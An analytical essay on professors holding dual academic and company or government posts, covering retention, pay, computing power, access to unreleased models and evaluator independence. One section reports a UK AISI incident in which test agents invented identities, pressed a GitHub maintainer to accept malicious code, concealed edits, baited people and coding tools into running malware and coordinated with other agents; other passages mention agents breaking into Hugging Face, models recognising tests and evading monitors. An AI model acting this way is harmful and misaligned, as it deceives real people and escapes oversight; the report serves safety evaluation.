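In 2018 Facebook was hiring AI professors without asking them to resign from their universities. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, spent 80% of his time at the company and remained a professor at New York University, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, three computer science professors, attacked the practice in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". As Axios summarised it, they argued that dual affiliation harms students and hobbles research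 and innovation. Spelled out, a case for that conclusion needs roughly these premises:

1. Supervising students and doing original research take most of a working week, so a professor who spends four days at a company cannot do them properly.
2. A company laboratory serves the company, so the professor acquires a second loyalty.
3. This loyalty affects which questions the professor studies, and which questions the students study.
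4. The company can hold back results that other researchers would have built on.
5. Universities train the next researchers and study questions that companies have no reason to pay for, so the public loses when professors do less of both.

Other critics supplied support for some of these premises. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, told Axios that an industrial laboratory is "also accountable to the corporation". On the fourth premise, Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who worked with Facebook until 2015, recalled that the company "clamped down hard on anything being published" after an outcry over an experiment on its users' emotions, according to Times Higher Education's *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*

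LeCun made the case for dual affiliation in July 2018, in Facebook's announcement of new laboratories (Facebook, 2018). He wrote that professors with two posts keep teaching, advising students and publishing, much as many professors of medicine, law and business do, and that they control their own research agendas. Facebook also gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money, and it increased the number of doctoral students it supported in Paris from 15 to 40. According to GeekWire, LeCun told reporters that the company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property.

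LeCun contrasted Facebook's approach with that of Uber, which had hired about 40 researchers from one Carnegie Mellon robotics centre. He argued that Facebook had no reason to copy Uber because Facebook needed universities to train its future employees (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook’s Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*). Carnegie Mellon's computer science dean also welcomed the split posts because the two professors Facebook hired there would go on teaching, the university reported.

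The argument about future employees gives one company a reason for restraint, but it does not restrain an industry. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the University of Washington, called the hiring a tragedy of the commons. If ten companies each take two professors from a department of 40, half the department has a second employer, even though every company has kept to LeCun's limit. The comparison with medicine is also less reassuring than it sounds, because medical schools had to write rules for this problem. *Faculty Employment Outside of the University*, from the American Association of University Professors, quotes the medical schools' 1990 guidelines on conflicts of commitment, under which a professor's obligations to students and colleagues are paramount.

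The dispute continues. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a talk that held up Washington's computer science department as an example because a large share of its faculty had half-time posts in industry. Fortnow understood why both sides needed the arrangement but doubted it was a good thing.

### When the second employer is a government

The first premise applies equally to a government post, because a professor who spends three weeks testing an unreleased model is away from students for three weeks, whoever pays. UIDP, an American association of universities and companies, reports that the University of Washington gives an additional faculty adviser to students who work with a professor on the professor's company research. A university that lends professors to a testing body could copy this rule.

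The second premise is weaker for a government. Samsa (2020) proposes that institutions should worry about an outside relationship when its time or money could create a dual loyalty. A testing body takes as much time as a company but pays far less, and it has no product to sell. It still has interests, such as avoiding embarrassment for its minister. The third premise carries over too, since a testing body needs work on hacking and weapons, and its director cannot promise the free choice of subject that LeCun promised. But the objection to this steering is weaker, because a government at least claims to choose subjects for the public's benefit.

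The fourth premise can be stronger for a government than for a company, because Facebook could decide to be open, while a professor with a security clearance is legally bound to keep secrets. The fifth premise holds only in part, since the researcher still works for the public but students still lose their teacher. A government that borrows professors therefore avoids the worst of the 2018 objections but still faces the one about students.

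### How many AI academics leave

The most detailed count of departures is in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022). From 2004 to 2018, 211 AI professors fully or partly left North American universities, about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in companies and 62 founded startups.

An earlier version of the study counted partial departures separately. It found 153 professors who left and another 68 who moved into industry while keeping part-time university roles, according to Metz (2019), in *When the A.I. Professor Leaves, Students Suffer, Study Says*. About three in ten of those who moved kept a university post. Dual affiliation preserved part of the 68 professors' time for the universities if they would otherwise have resigned, but took much of it away if they would otherwise have stayed. The count doesn't show which would have happened, and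 a similar count of professors on loan to a ministry wouldn't either.

Gofman and Jin mainly studied what happened to the students, following 504 graduates of 84 universities who founded AI startups. They compared the number of founders from each university, and the money they raised, with how many AI professors had left before they graduated. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the number of founders fell by nearly 5% and their early funding by 20%, or $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, probably because many of those students had already learned from the professor. Startups in other areas of information technology showed no such decline, so a general local downturn is an unlikely explanation.

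The 5% figure is about founding companies, which is not what a government wants from its testers, so it is weak evidence about public service. But the proposed mechanism, that students learn less when an expert leaves, would also apply if the expert left for a ministry.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, studied a much larger group, using the affiliations listed on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. They focused on researchers they could follow for at least five years, and used a survival model to estimate the chance that someone who had not yet moved to industry would do so in a given year. Researchers in deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, were more likely to move, as were those whose papers were cited more. The net flow from universities to industry was growing, particularly from elite institutions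 to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

Jurowetzki and colleagues analysed the consequences of moving to industry in a sample where about 10% of researchers made the move. They matched each of these researchers with a similar one who stayed in academia and compared the two before and after the move. The movers' citations rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they spent in industry. The matching covered field, publications, citations, gender and years observed, but it could not account for ambition or a preference for working in a company.

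The study sorts affiliations into industry and non-industry, and it counts government agencies as non-industry. A professor who joins a government laboratory therefore looks the same as one who stays at a university. So the study can show people leaving the public sector for companies, but not whether a government post, full-time or shared, delays that move.

Inside Higher Ed (2022) reported that universities generally succeed when they try to hire AI faculty, but have created too few posts for the growing number of new PhDs who want one. If so, a testing body could recruit young researchers without taking them from a university, and the shortage would mainly concern the deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers whom Jurowetzki and colleagues found more likely to move to industry.

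All these studies end before the release of ChatGPT, and more recent evidence is anecdotal. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, according to Smith (2025), and more than half the people who wrote its first paper on the Llama language models had left within months of publication. LeCun, who joined in 2013, was by then planning to leave for his own startup. A dual post can evidently last 12 years, although few professors run the laboratory that employs them. The Computing Research Association's *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (2025) lists dual appointments among the workable solutions to barriers between universities and companies, but this is based on the judgement of workshop participants and not on data about how long anyone stayed.

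### What a second affiliation does to output

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 AI researchers who worked with a university team and a company team at the same time, and compared each researcher's papers from the two settings. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received 115 citations on average, against 38 for other papers. Most of that gap came from companies hiring better researchers. For the same person, company involvement raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the statistical model, and made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited.

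Yue attributes the gain to companies' resources because it was larger at companies that published more AI research. The researchers also moved towards subjects useful to the company, such as language processing, and away from joint work with medicine, biochemistry and physics. Researchers choose which team gets which idea, which weakens the comparison. If they take their most promising ideas to the team with more computers, some of the apparent gain comes from the ideas themselves.

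A government post would probably not produce the same gain, because most testing bodies have fewer resources than Google and their staff cannot publish much of their most important work. Yue's results still make it hard to argue that splitting time between two jobs necessarily makes research worse, though they do not show whether students noticed a difference.

### One researcher and four offers

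Suppose a computer science professor in Britain is choosing between four posts in late 2026. The professorship pays £100,000, plus a 15% pension contribution. A company offers £500,000 in salary and shares, plus £25,000 for a pension. These figures are assumptions, but the company's offer is not extravagant, since Gofman and Jin note that OpenAI paid one young researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016.

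The full-time government post pays £145,000, the top of the range UK AISI advertised for senior technical staff in 2025, and £70,000 of it counts towards the pension. The dual post is three days a week at the institute, the minimum it asked of research directors, and two at the university.

| | Company | Government, full time | Professorship | Dual post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £500,000 | £145,000 | £100,000 | £127,000 |
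| Employer's pension contribution | £25,000 | £20,279 | £15,000 | £18,167 |
| Total | £525,000 | £165,279 | £115,000 | £145,167 |
| Job security | At the company's discretion | 24 months | Permanent | Permanent for the university's two days |
| Return to a chair | Only if the university grants leave | Only if the university grants leave | Not needed | Never left |
| Students | Few or none | Few or none | Full group | Smaller group |
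| Publishing | Company decides | Secrecy and access agreements limit it | Free | Free for university work only |

The dual post pays £30,000 a year more than the professorship, £20,000 less than full-time government work and about £380,000 less than the company. It therefore cannot keep anyone whose main concern is money. It could appeal to someone who wants to do public work but will not give up a professorship for a 24-month contract.

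The right to return probably matters more than the differences between the three public offers. A guide for PhD students, *Working in industry is a one-way street out of academia*, warns that a professor can always get a job in industry, but someone who has spent a while there will find it very hard to get an academic post. The same could happen to a tester who spends two years on confidential work and has few papers to show a hiring committee. Other countries reduce this risk. A German professor on leave keeps the post and the state pension, and an American on loan to an agency usually keeps tenure and the university's salary.

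Companies can offer the same protection, however. If the professor spent three days a week at a company and two at the university, the total would be £361,000, which is £216,000 more than the government version, with the same students and the same permanent contract. Facebook was already offering such splits in 2018, so tenure and students do not give a testing body an advantage over companies. It has to compete on the work itself, such as access to secret knowledge about threats or the chance to influence policy.

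Universities also limit who can accept such an offer. UT Austin's *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty* lets a professor keep between 20% and 80% of a post while working for an approved outside employer. The professor normally needs tenure, three full-time years at the university and good annual reviews. These conditions protect students, but they exclude younger researchers, who have the least security and do much of the technical work in testing.

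### How long people stay

Germany comes closest to having a retention figure. The GWK knew of fewer than ten cases of a professor returning to the university among almost 1,000 joint professorships, or under 1%. This figure omits professors who left for a company, as some reportedly have without telling the university.

The published terms of the other arrangements show how long someone may stay, but not how long people actually do. UK AISI's exceptional appointments last 24 months, and the Civil Service Commission's list does not record what happened afterwards. Loans to the American centre can last four years. Los Alamos can renew its joint appointments, but its principles do not show how often it does.

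French researchers at the CNRS have permanent posts, so one would expect them to stay longest, but a fall in applicants suggests that job security no longer attracts people as it did. In Singapore, the only case is the professor who heads the institute, which is too little to judge by. In Canada, counting chair holders would be a misleading measure of retention, because a professor such as Jeff Clune can hold a chair and also co-found a start-up.

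Without such figures, one can still calculate how long a dual post would have to last to match a full-time one. Suppose a new tester needs six months of full-time work to become useful. A 24-month full-time appointment then gives the government 18 useful months. A half-time appointee would need a year to learn the job and four years in all to give the equivalent of those 18 months. An appointee working a third of the week would need six years.

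University rules can make that hard. According to UIDP, the University of Washington lets professors take leave from up to half of their post for at most four years. After that, they must reduce the leave to a third or permanently give up half of the post. A half-time tester would reach the break-even point just as the leave ran out. Leave of up to a third has no time limit, so it could last the six years, but someone who is present less than two days a week could hardly lead an urgent test. A dual post is therefore worthwhile for a testing body mainly when it lasts well beyond a normal temporary appointment, and nobody has shown that dual posts last that long.

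### Training people for companies

Critics of temporary appointments can object that the government pays to train people for the companies it tests. A tester learns how to get past a model's safeguards and gets to know staff at several developers, both of which are valuable to a company. If 100 of UK AISI's technical staff had 24-month appointments and left when these ended, the institute would have to replace 50 a year. If training took six months, a quarter of what it spent on their salaries would go to people who were still learning.

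A tester who leaves the institute can still improve a company's own safety tests, or return to a university and teach students who may later apply to the institute. The evidence on this is mixed. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations to researchers who move to companies first rise and then fade, which suggests that these researchers contribute less and less to public knowledge over time. Their study covers academics rather than government testers, but there is no obvious reason why a tester's knowledge would stay public for longer.

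The reply is stronger for people who go back to a university. A dual post has an advantage here because the professor is teaching all along, but the advantage covers only what the professor may discuss, which excludes the confidential tests.

How much a departure hurts also depends on the institution. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues for strong public institutions in which committees and peer review, not individual stars, decide how to use resources and which ideas to pursue. A testing body organised in this way would write down its methods and have several people able to run each test, so it could keep testing after a well-known professor left. This would not solve the pay problem, but it would make a two-year appointment less risky for the government. It would also help if testing bodies published anonymous yearly figures on how many technical staff had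 left, after how long, and whether they went to a company, a university or another part of government.

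## Computing power and access to unreleased models

A testing body has to equip the researchers it retains. To run experiments, they need processors, which a government can buy. They also need access to models. The most capable models belong to companies, so testing one before its release requires either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. Universities are short of both processors and model access, and more processors would not give them access to unreleased models.

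When an outside body tests a closed model, the model normally stays on the developer's servers and the tester queries it through an interface. The tester's machines only score the answers and run the simulated networks in which an agent works. An institute with few chips can therefore test a frontier model if the developer grants access, which a professor with thousands of chips would also need. Chips matter for other work, such as running open-weight models or training small models to test whether removing dangerous material from the training data leaves them without that knowledge.

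### Time on public machines

Several governments own machines large enough for this work. The table gives their size in 2025. The chips differ in type and speed, so the counts are only a rough guide.

| Machine | Where | AI chips | Who allocates the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 | UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder |
| JUPITER | Jülich research centre, Germany | About 24,000 | EuroHPC, a European supercomputing body, and German bodies, about half each |
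| Jean Zay | A CNRS computing centre near Paris | 1,456 of the newest type, plus older ones | GENCI, a company owned by the French state and public research bodies |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 37,888 | Department of Energy programmes |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | 63,744 | Department of Energy programmes |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 44,544 | NNSA, mainly for nuclear weapons work |

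Testing needs only a small part of a machine like Isambard-AI. A team running a large open-weight model on 16 chips for three weeks would use 8,064 chip-hours, less than 0.02% of the about 47.7 million that Isambard-AI has in a year. Twenty such runs at once would use about a third of one percent. The rules for getting time on the machine are therefore a bigger obstacle than its size.

Under those rules, computing time generally goes to projects that reviewers approve on scientific merit. Jean Zay is free for open research if the team publishes its results. That condition suited the international group that trained the open language model BLOOM there in 2022, but it would rule out a confidential test. Much of the time on Frontier and Aurora is awarded through INCITE, an annual competition open to universities and companies, and someone who has only a week with an unreleased model cannot wait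 for a yearly deadline.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a programme that pools time on government computers with contributions from companies and offers both to researchers based in the United States. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, and its first call favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. These credits pay for models that OpenAI already sells, so NAIRR can ease a shortage of money or chips without giving researchers access to unreleased models.

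Isambard-AI has the clearest link to AI safety of these machines because UK AISI was promised priority access to it. A professor on the institute's staff could presumably use that time for the institute's work, but a student would have to apply for thesis computing time through the ordinary calls unless the institute adopted the thesis as a joint project. A joint professor at Jülich can apply through the university or the centre. In each case the second post gives the professor another route to computing time, which the university may already provide. The second post adds most in the United States, where only people with a laboratory connection and a clearance can use El Capitan.

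### From the public product to the weights

Charnock and colleagues classify model access by how much of the model a tester can examine or modify. Black-box access lets the tester send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and may let the tester fine-tune the model on chosen data. White-box access covers the whole model, including its activations (the internal signals it produces as it works) and its gradients, which show how changes to the model would change its answers.

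A tester's level of access affects what a test can detect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance. A grey-box tester who knows what the dangerous answer looks like can get its probability directly from the model. This works only for wordings the tester thinks of, so it does not replace ordinary questioning.

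Black-box access can be strong if it includes a helpful-only version, disabled filters and the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of third-party assessment, instead classifies helpful-only versions as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code and logs. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it gave "black-box access" unless the company lists what that access included.

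Testers also need information and time. A model that fails a question about weapons may lack the knowledge or may be following a hidden instruction not to answer, and a tester who can read its instructions can often tell which. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine model access and information, and match them to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
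|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the test |

The code asks developers to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Deeper access might achieve little without more time, because testers seldom have their tools for examining a new model's internals ready on the first day.

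### What testers obtained in 2026

Universities normally get the public product with its safeguards on, and have white-box access only to open-weight models. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that many independent organisations had access through public interfaces or during short windows that rarely opened more than a few weeks before release, and that access was at the developer's discretion.

Government institutes get more access. UK AISI and CAISSI test versions with reduced safeguards, which is strong black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms, though the British dispute of autumn 2026 showed that a government cannot count on getting it. Private testers can get similar versions. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that xAI had given outsiders a helpful-only or base model, meaning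 one not trained to refuse harmful requests.

The non-profit evaluator METR has had the deepest access to the companies. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to stop. The companies could have withdrawn without public notice, so METR had access only as long as they allowed it.

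Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testers want to work inside AI companies. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during internal use, and a test of the finished model could not have caught them. Risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see through an interface. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so one that behaves well when tested may behave differently in use. An earlier Apollo Research paper (2026) argued that this makes white-box access necessary. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about internal use holds whoever does the testing.

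In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged the terms weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators to disclose what kind of access they have, which would let outsiders settle such disputes.

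A professor who wants to study an unreleased model may do better with a post at METR than at a public institute, at least where the company has given METR access.

### Who else may see the model

A professor with a government post may be unable to share its access to unreleased models with their research group. Suppose a professor on loan to CAISI supervises eight doctoral students, five of them from abroad. The confidentiality terms exclude all eight, because the developer gave access to the centre, not to the university. If the centre wanted to hire one of the students, its citizenship rule would exclude the five from abroad. The three Americans would still need a clearance for any classified part of the test.

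Britain's rules exclude fewer people. A foreign doctoral student in their third year would usually meet the residence requirement for the lower levels of vetting, but would have to join the institute, with a contract and a supervisor there.

Export law can override both employers, because the United States treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on its soil as an export to that person's country. American universities usually rely on an exemption for fundamental research, meaning work whose results they are free to publish. The exemption covers the results but not confidential technology that a company supplies, and a university loses the exemption for a project if it lets the company veto publication.

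Developers have practical reasons to limit who gets access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study, lists seven kinds of security risk, including accidental exposure, stolen logins and access that persists after the work has ended. Part-time testers clearly pose the last of these risks, because someone who tests a model in March and again in September needs a login both times, and somebody has to remember to close it in between. The framework drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it might apply to a professor's university work but not to the same professor's government work.

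The professor could also unintentionally reveal confidential know-how in a weekly group meeting. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Keeping students on general problems, as a German joint professor could, limits this risk. The professor would take the students' methods to the confidential test and bring back only what the developer and the institute had cleared.

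### The incident at the UK institute

In August 2026, UK AISI explained how agents in its hacking tests came to act against real people in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a hacking challenge. Seven models made 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

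On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the run and found that the agent had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days.

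The agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the people who maintained the project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious programs. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

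The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The five other models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent trials, since most of the actions belonged to one long effort and some agents built on what others had left, so these counts do not imply that Mythos 5 has a 21% chance of misbehaving in a given run.

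The agents got out through the internet connection that the institute had provided. None broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the prompt was correct. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with earlier models. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider.

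The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test and limit where the agent can go. Monitors watch runs as they happen and can block an action. The institute also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and designs each test on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, the institute reported that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and was resuming most of its testing. By December it was again publishing results from pre-deployment tests, including *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that models are losing some of the properties that let monitors catch them. This affects how long the new monitoring will be enough.

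### Could a university host such tests?

A university could arguably host unreleased models safely. The institute's remedies are network engineering, monitoring and careful design, none of which depends on secret intelligence or on powers that only a state has. Many universities already run laboratories for dangerous pathogens under outside inspection. The institute's own failure also shows that being part of a government does not make a host safe.

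The incident still counts against a university, because the damage was limited by a security team that was watching traffic for the whole organisation and had the authority to stop every run and cut off access to the most capable models. On a campus, each research group tends to run its own machines, and a Tor connection may belong to a student with a good reason to use it. A university would probably have taken longer to notice, and its lawyers would then have had to deal with GitHub, the maintainer and two developers. It would also have needed the kind of help the institute got from the National Cyber Security Centre.

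A university could greatly reduce the danger by running agents on a network with no outside connection, which would close the route the agents used in July. The test would then understate what the model can do, because a real attacker has internet access. This hardly matters to a professor comparing test methods, but it may matter a great deal to a government that has to judge how dangerous an unreleased model is, so tests with live internet access belong at a site built for them.

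Open-weight models complicate this division of labour. A developer that lends an unreleased model can insist on checking the tester's security first. With an open-weight model, a research group can remove the safeguards and run it on a hacking challenge without anyone's permission. A university could therefore repeat the July incident without any outside body having checked its network. Its own research office would have to set a rule for such tests, much as a biosafety committee does, and the funders that allocate time on the public machines could require one.

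### A legal power instead of consent

Britain still relies on developers' consent for access to their models. The AI Security Institute said in October 2026 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself since 2 August 2026. The Commission can do so when a company's documents leave unclear whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

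The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This could reach well beyond black-box testing, although the Act does not define levels of access. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The code of practice, by contrast, is voluntary, and its 20 business days are for the independent evaluators a signatory brings in.

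The EU's power to evaluate models is weakest before release, when testers most want access. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it does not cover an unreleased model, even one that its own staff use every day. The Commission could answer that some internal use counts, because the Act's preamble exempts a company's use of its own model only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Until a court decides, the EU's power is clearest for models that the public can already use, while an institute that relies on developers' consent may see them earlier. The threat of an evaluation after release could still persuade a developer to cooperate before it.

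The Act also lets professors evaluate models without leaving their university or taking a second job. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation. Panel members must be independent of every AI provider, which excludes professors who work part-time for a developer. The law would require that an appointed professor be given access, but the professor would still owe confidentiality, and their students would not have access.

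## Independence and credible evaluations

The EU requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider, but this rule addresses only one way an evaluator can be compromised. A tester with no company ties may still work for a minister who dislikes the result, or hope for a job at the company whose model they are testing.

### Developers, ministers and the next job

An evaluator can depend on a developer through funding, shareholdings or access to its models. Financial accounts show funding, and disclosure forms, where required, show shareholdings. Access is harder to check because companies and evaluators rarely publish their agreements. The most important clauses let the company withdraw the model, delete passages of the report or stop its publication.

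Ministers have power over an evaluator because they can set its mandate, dismiss people, and classify its findings. Outsiders can usually find out who set a body's task and who can remove its head, but a classified finding may leave no public trace. Conflicts of interest arising from a researcher's own career are the hardest to check, because they may involve a future employer. The US Department of Energy's new rule on grants covers pending employment, but no form can capture a tester's hope of joining a developer next year.

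| Arrangement | Ties to developers | Ties to ministers | The researcher's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| German joint professorships | Public salary; any access to unreleased models would need a developer's consent | A minister cannot easily end a lifetime post, but the appointment agreement can impose secrecy | Most have a civil service post to return to, except on the Thuringia model |
| US national laboratories | Staff may not test a company in which they have a job or large stake, or its rivals; the laboratories themselves need developers' models for the Genesis Mission | The Department of Energy sponsors and reviews the laboratory | A visiting professor stays on the university's payroll |
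| French mixed research units | Public salaries; the CNRS checks staff moves to companies | Researchers choose their subjects, but government offices steer INESIA, which does the testing | Permanent public posts |
| UK AISI | Access by consent; the developer sees the report first | Part of a ministry | Often a 24-month appointment, then a new job |
| CAISSI | Access by consent; criminal law on conflicts of interest covers academics on loan | White House officials help manage it, and officials reportedly told it to pause public reports | Academics on loan usually keep tenure |
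| Canada and Singapore | Canadian chair holders can found AI companies; Singapore's centre develops products with firms | Canada's CIFAR chooses projects itself; a government agency leads Singapore's institute | University posts, though Canadian researchers need the next grant |

The researchers most independent of ministers have the least access to unreleased models. Canadian grant holders and members of French mixed units can mostly choose their own questions, but they seldom test a model before its release. UK AISI and CAISSI, which both belong to government departments, do so regularly, probably because developers are more willing to share a dangerous model with a body that has the state's security and standing. Developers can withdraw this access regardless of who employs the testers. A second affiliation can therefore help mainly with the last two columns of the table.

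A testing body's mandate can also bias it, even if no minister interferes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help British firms become trusted providers of AI testing, in a domestic market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute with that job would find it harder to report that one of those firms' tests did not work.

### What tenure protects

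The argument for giving evaluators a university chair is about job security. A ministry can end an evaluator's appointment or let it expire, so an evaluator with no other job has a reason to soften a bad result. A professor with a permanent post would still have a job after displeasing the ministry. Someone who holds both posts should therefore be willing to publish findings that a full-time official would keep quiet.

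A professor who works three days a week at UK AISI and two at a university might find that a developer's repaired safeguards still fail. The developer may dispute this, and the ministry may not want to lose access to the next model. The university post can protect the professor's independence only if tenure covers work done for the government and the professor has the data and the right to publish the findings.

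Tenure limits what a university can do to a professor, but not what a ministry can do. Under the American Association of University Professors' 1940 statement on academic freedom, professors have full freedom to publish their research, but paid research should be based on an understanding with the university. The US Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the Constitution does not protect public employees from discipline for speech that is part of their official duties. The court left open whether this applies to academic scholarship, but a professor on loan to CAISI who writes a test report is doing official work, so any exception for scholarship would probably not help. Parliament ended American-style tenure for new British academics in 1988, although university rules still protect them from dismissal for unpopular opinions. German professors have the strongest protection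 because they hold lifetime civil service posts and have a constitutional right to freedom of research, but their contracts with a research centre can still restrict what they may release.

A professor with a dual affiliation would probably not control the evaluation data. The developer supplies the model under a confidentiality agreement with the government, and the institute keeps the test questions and the logs. The German template agreement lists the transfer of results to the centre as a matter to settle, and at Georgia Tech a laboratory that pays a professor on leave owns the professor's inventions there. A professor who returns to the university full time would normally have to leave the data behind.

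Several parties can review a jointly appointed professor's findings before publication. UK AISI sends its reports to the developer first, and the ministry decides what to publish. At Los Alamos, the stricter of the laboratory's and the university's policies applies. If the professor publishes anyway, the university might refuse to dismiss them, but the developer could sue and the government could end their appointment there. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act would also apply if the findings concerned security.

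It is hard to point to an evaluator who has relied on tenure to publish an unwelcome finding. A clear recent example of such a finding comes from METR, a non-profit that does not offer tenure. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its judgement that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, so METR released its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. METR could do this because its terms with Anthropic allowed it and it was willing to publish. Tenure may still have mattered in disputes that ended privately, which would leave no record.

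The chair does protect the professor's ability to resign. In the hypothetical British case of a professor with four offers, the dual post was worth about £145,000 a year and the professorship £115,000. A professor who quit the institute in protest and returned to the university full time would lose £30,000 a year, while a full-time tester with no chair would lose their whole £165,000 salary. The professor could not reveal the result, but could say publicly that they had resigned over a disagreement and could criticise whatever the institute did publish. This gives a ministry that knows it some reason to settle the disagreement before the professor resigns. The ability to resign is a weaker benefit than a right to publish, but it does not depend on who owns the data.

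### Two employers, two vetoes

Critics of dual posts can argue that they reduce independence, because someone with two employers needs permission from both. The second employer has its own lawyers, ethics board and press office, and its own reasons for caution. A university may want research money from a developer that the professor has criticised, or worry about export law or a ministry that funds its supercomputer.

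Whether dual affiliation makes it easier to publish unwelcome findings depends on the wording of the agreement. Suppose each institution would block one unwelcome finding in ten, and that they decide independently. If both must consent to publication, they will block 19% of unwelcome findings. If either may publish without the other, they will block only 1%. A single employer would block 10%. Real institutions tend to object to the same findings, which would push both figures towards 10%, but a gap between them would remain as long as the institutions sometimes disagreed.

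The developer's rights matter more than either. If the developer can also veto one finding in ten, the 1% rises to almost 11%. A university that wants to make its professors more independent should therefore negotiate a right to publish without the ministry's consent and ask what the ministry has promised the developer. The university has the most influence before the appointment begins, while the government is still trying to recruit the professor.

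### A persuasion study with university co-authors

UK AISI's best-known work with university co-authors is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study of how well AI models change people's political opinions, which *Science* published in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues.

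Each participant received an issue at random and rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Others read a message of about 200 words or had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated the same statements again, and the researchers compared the groups' average ratings.

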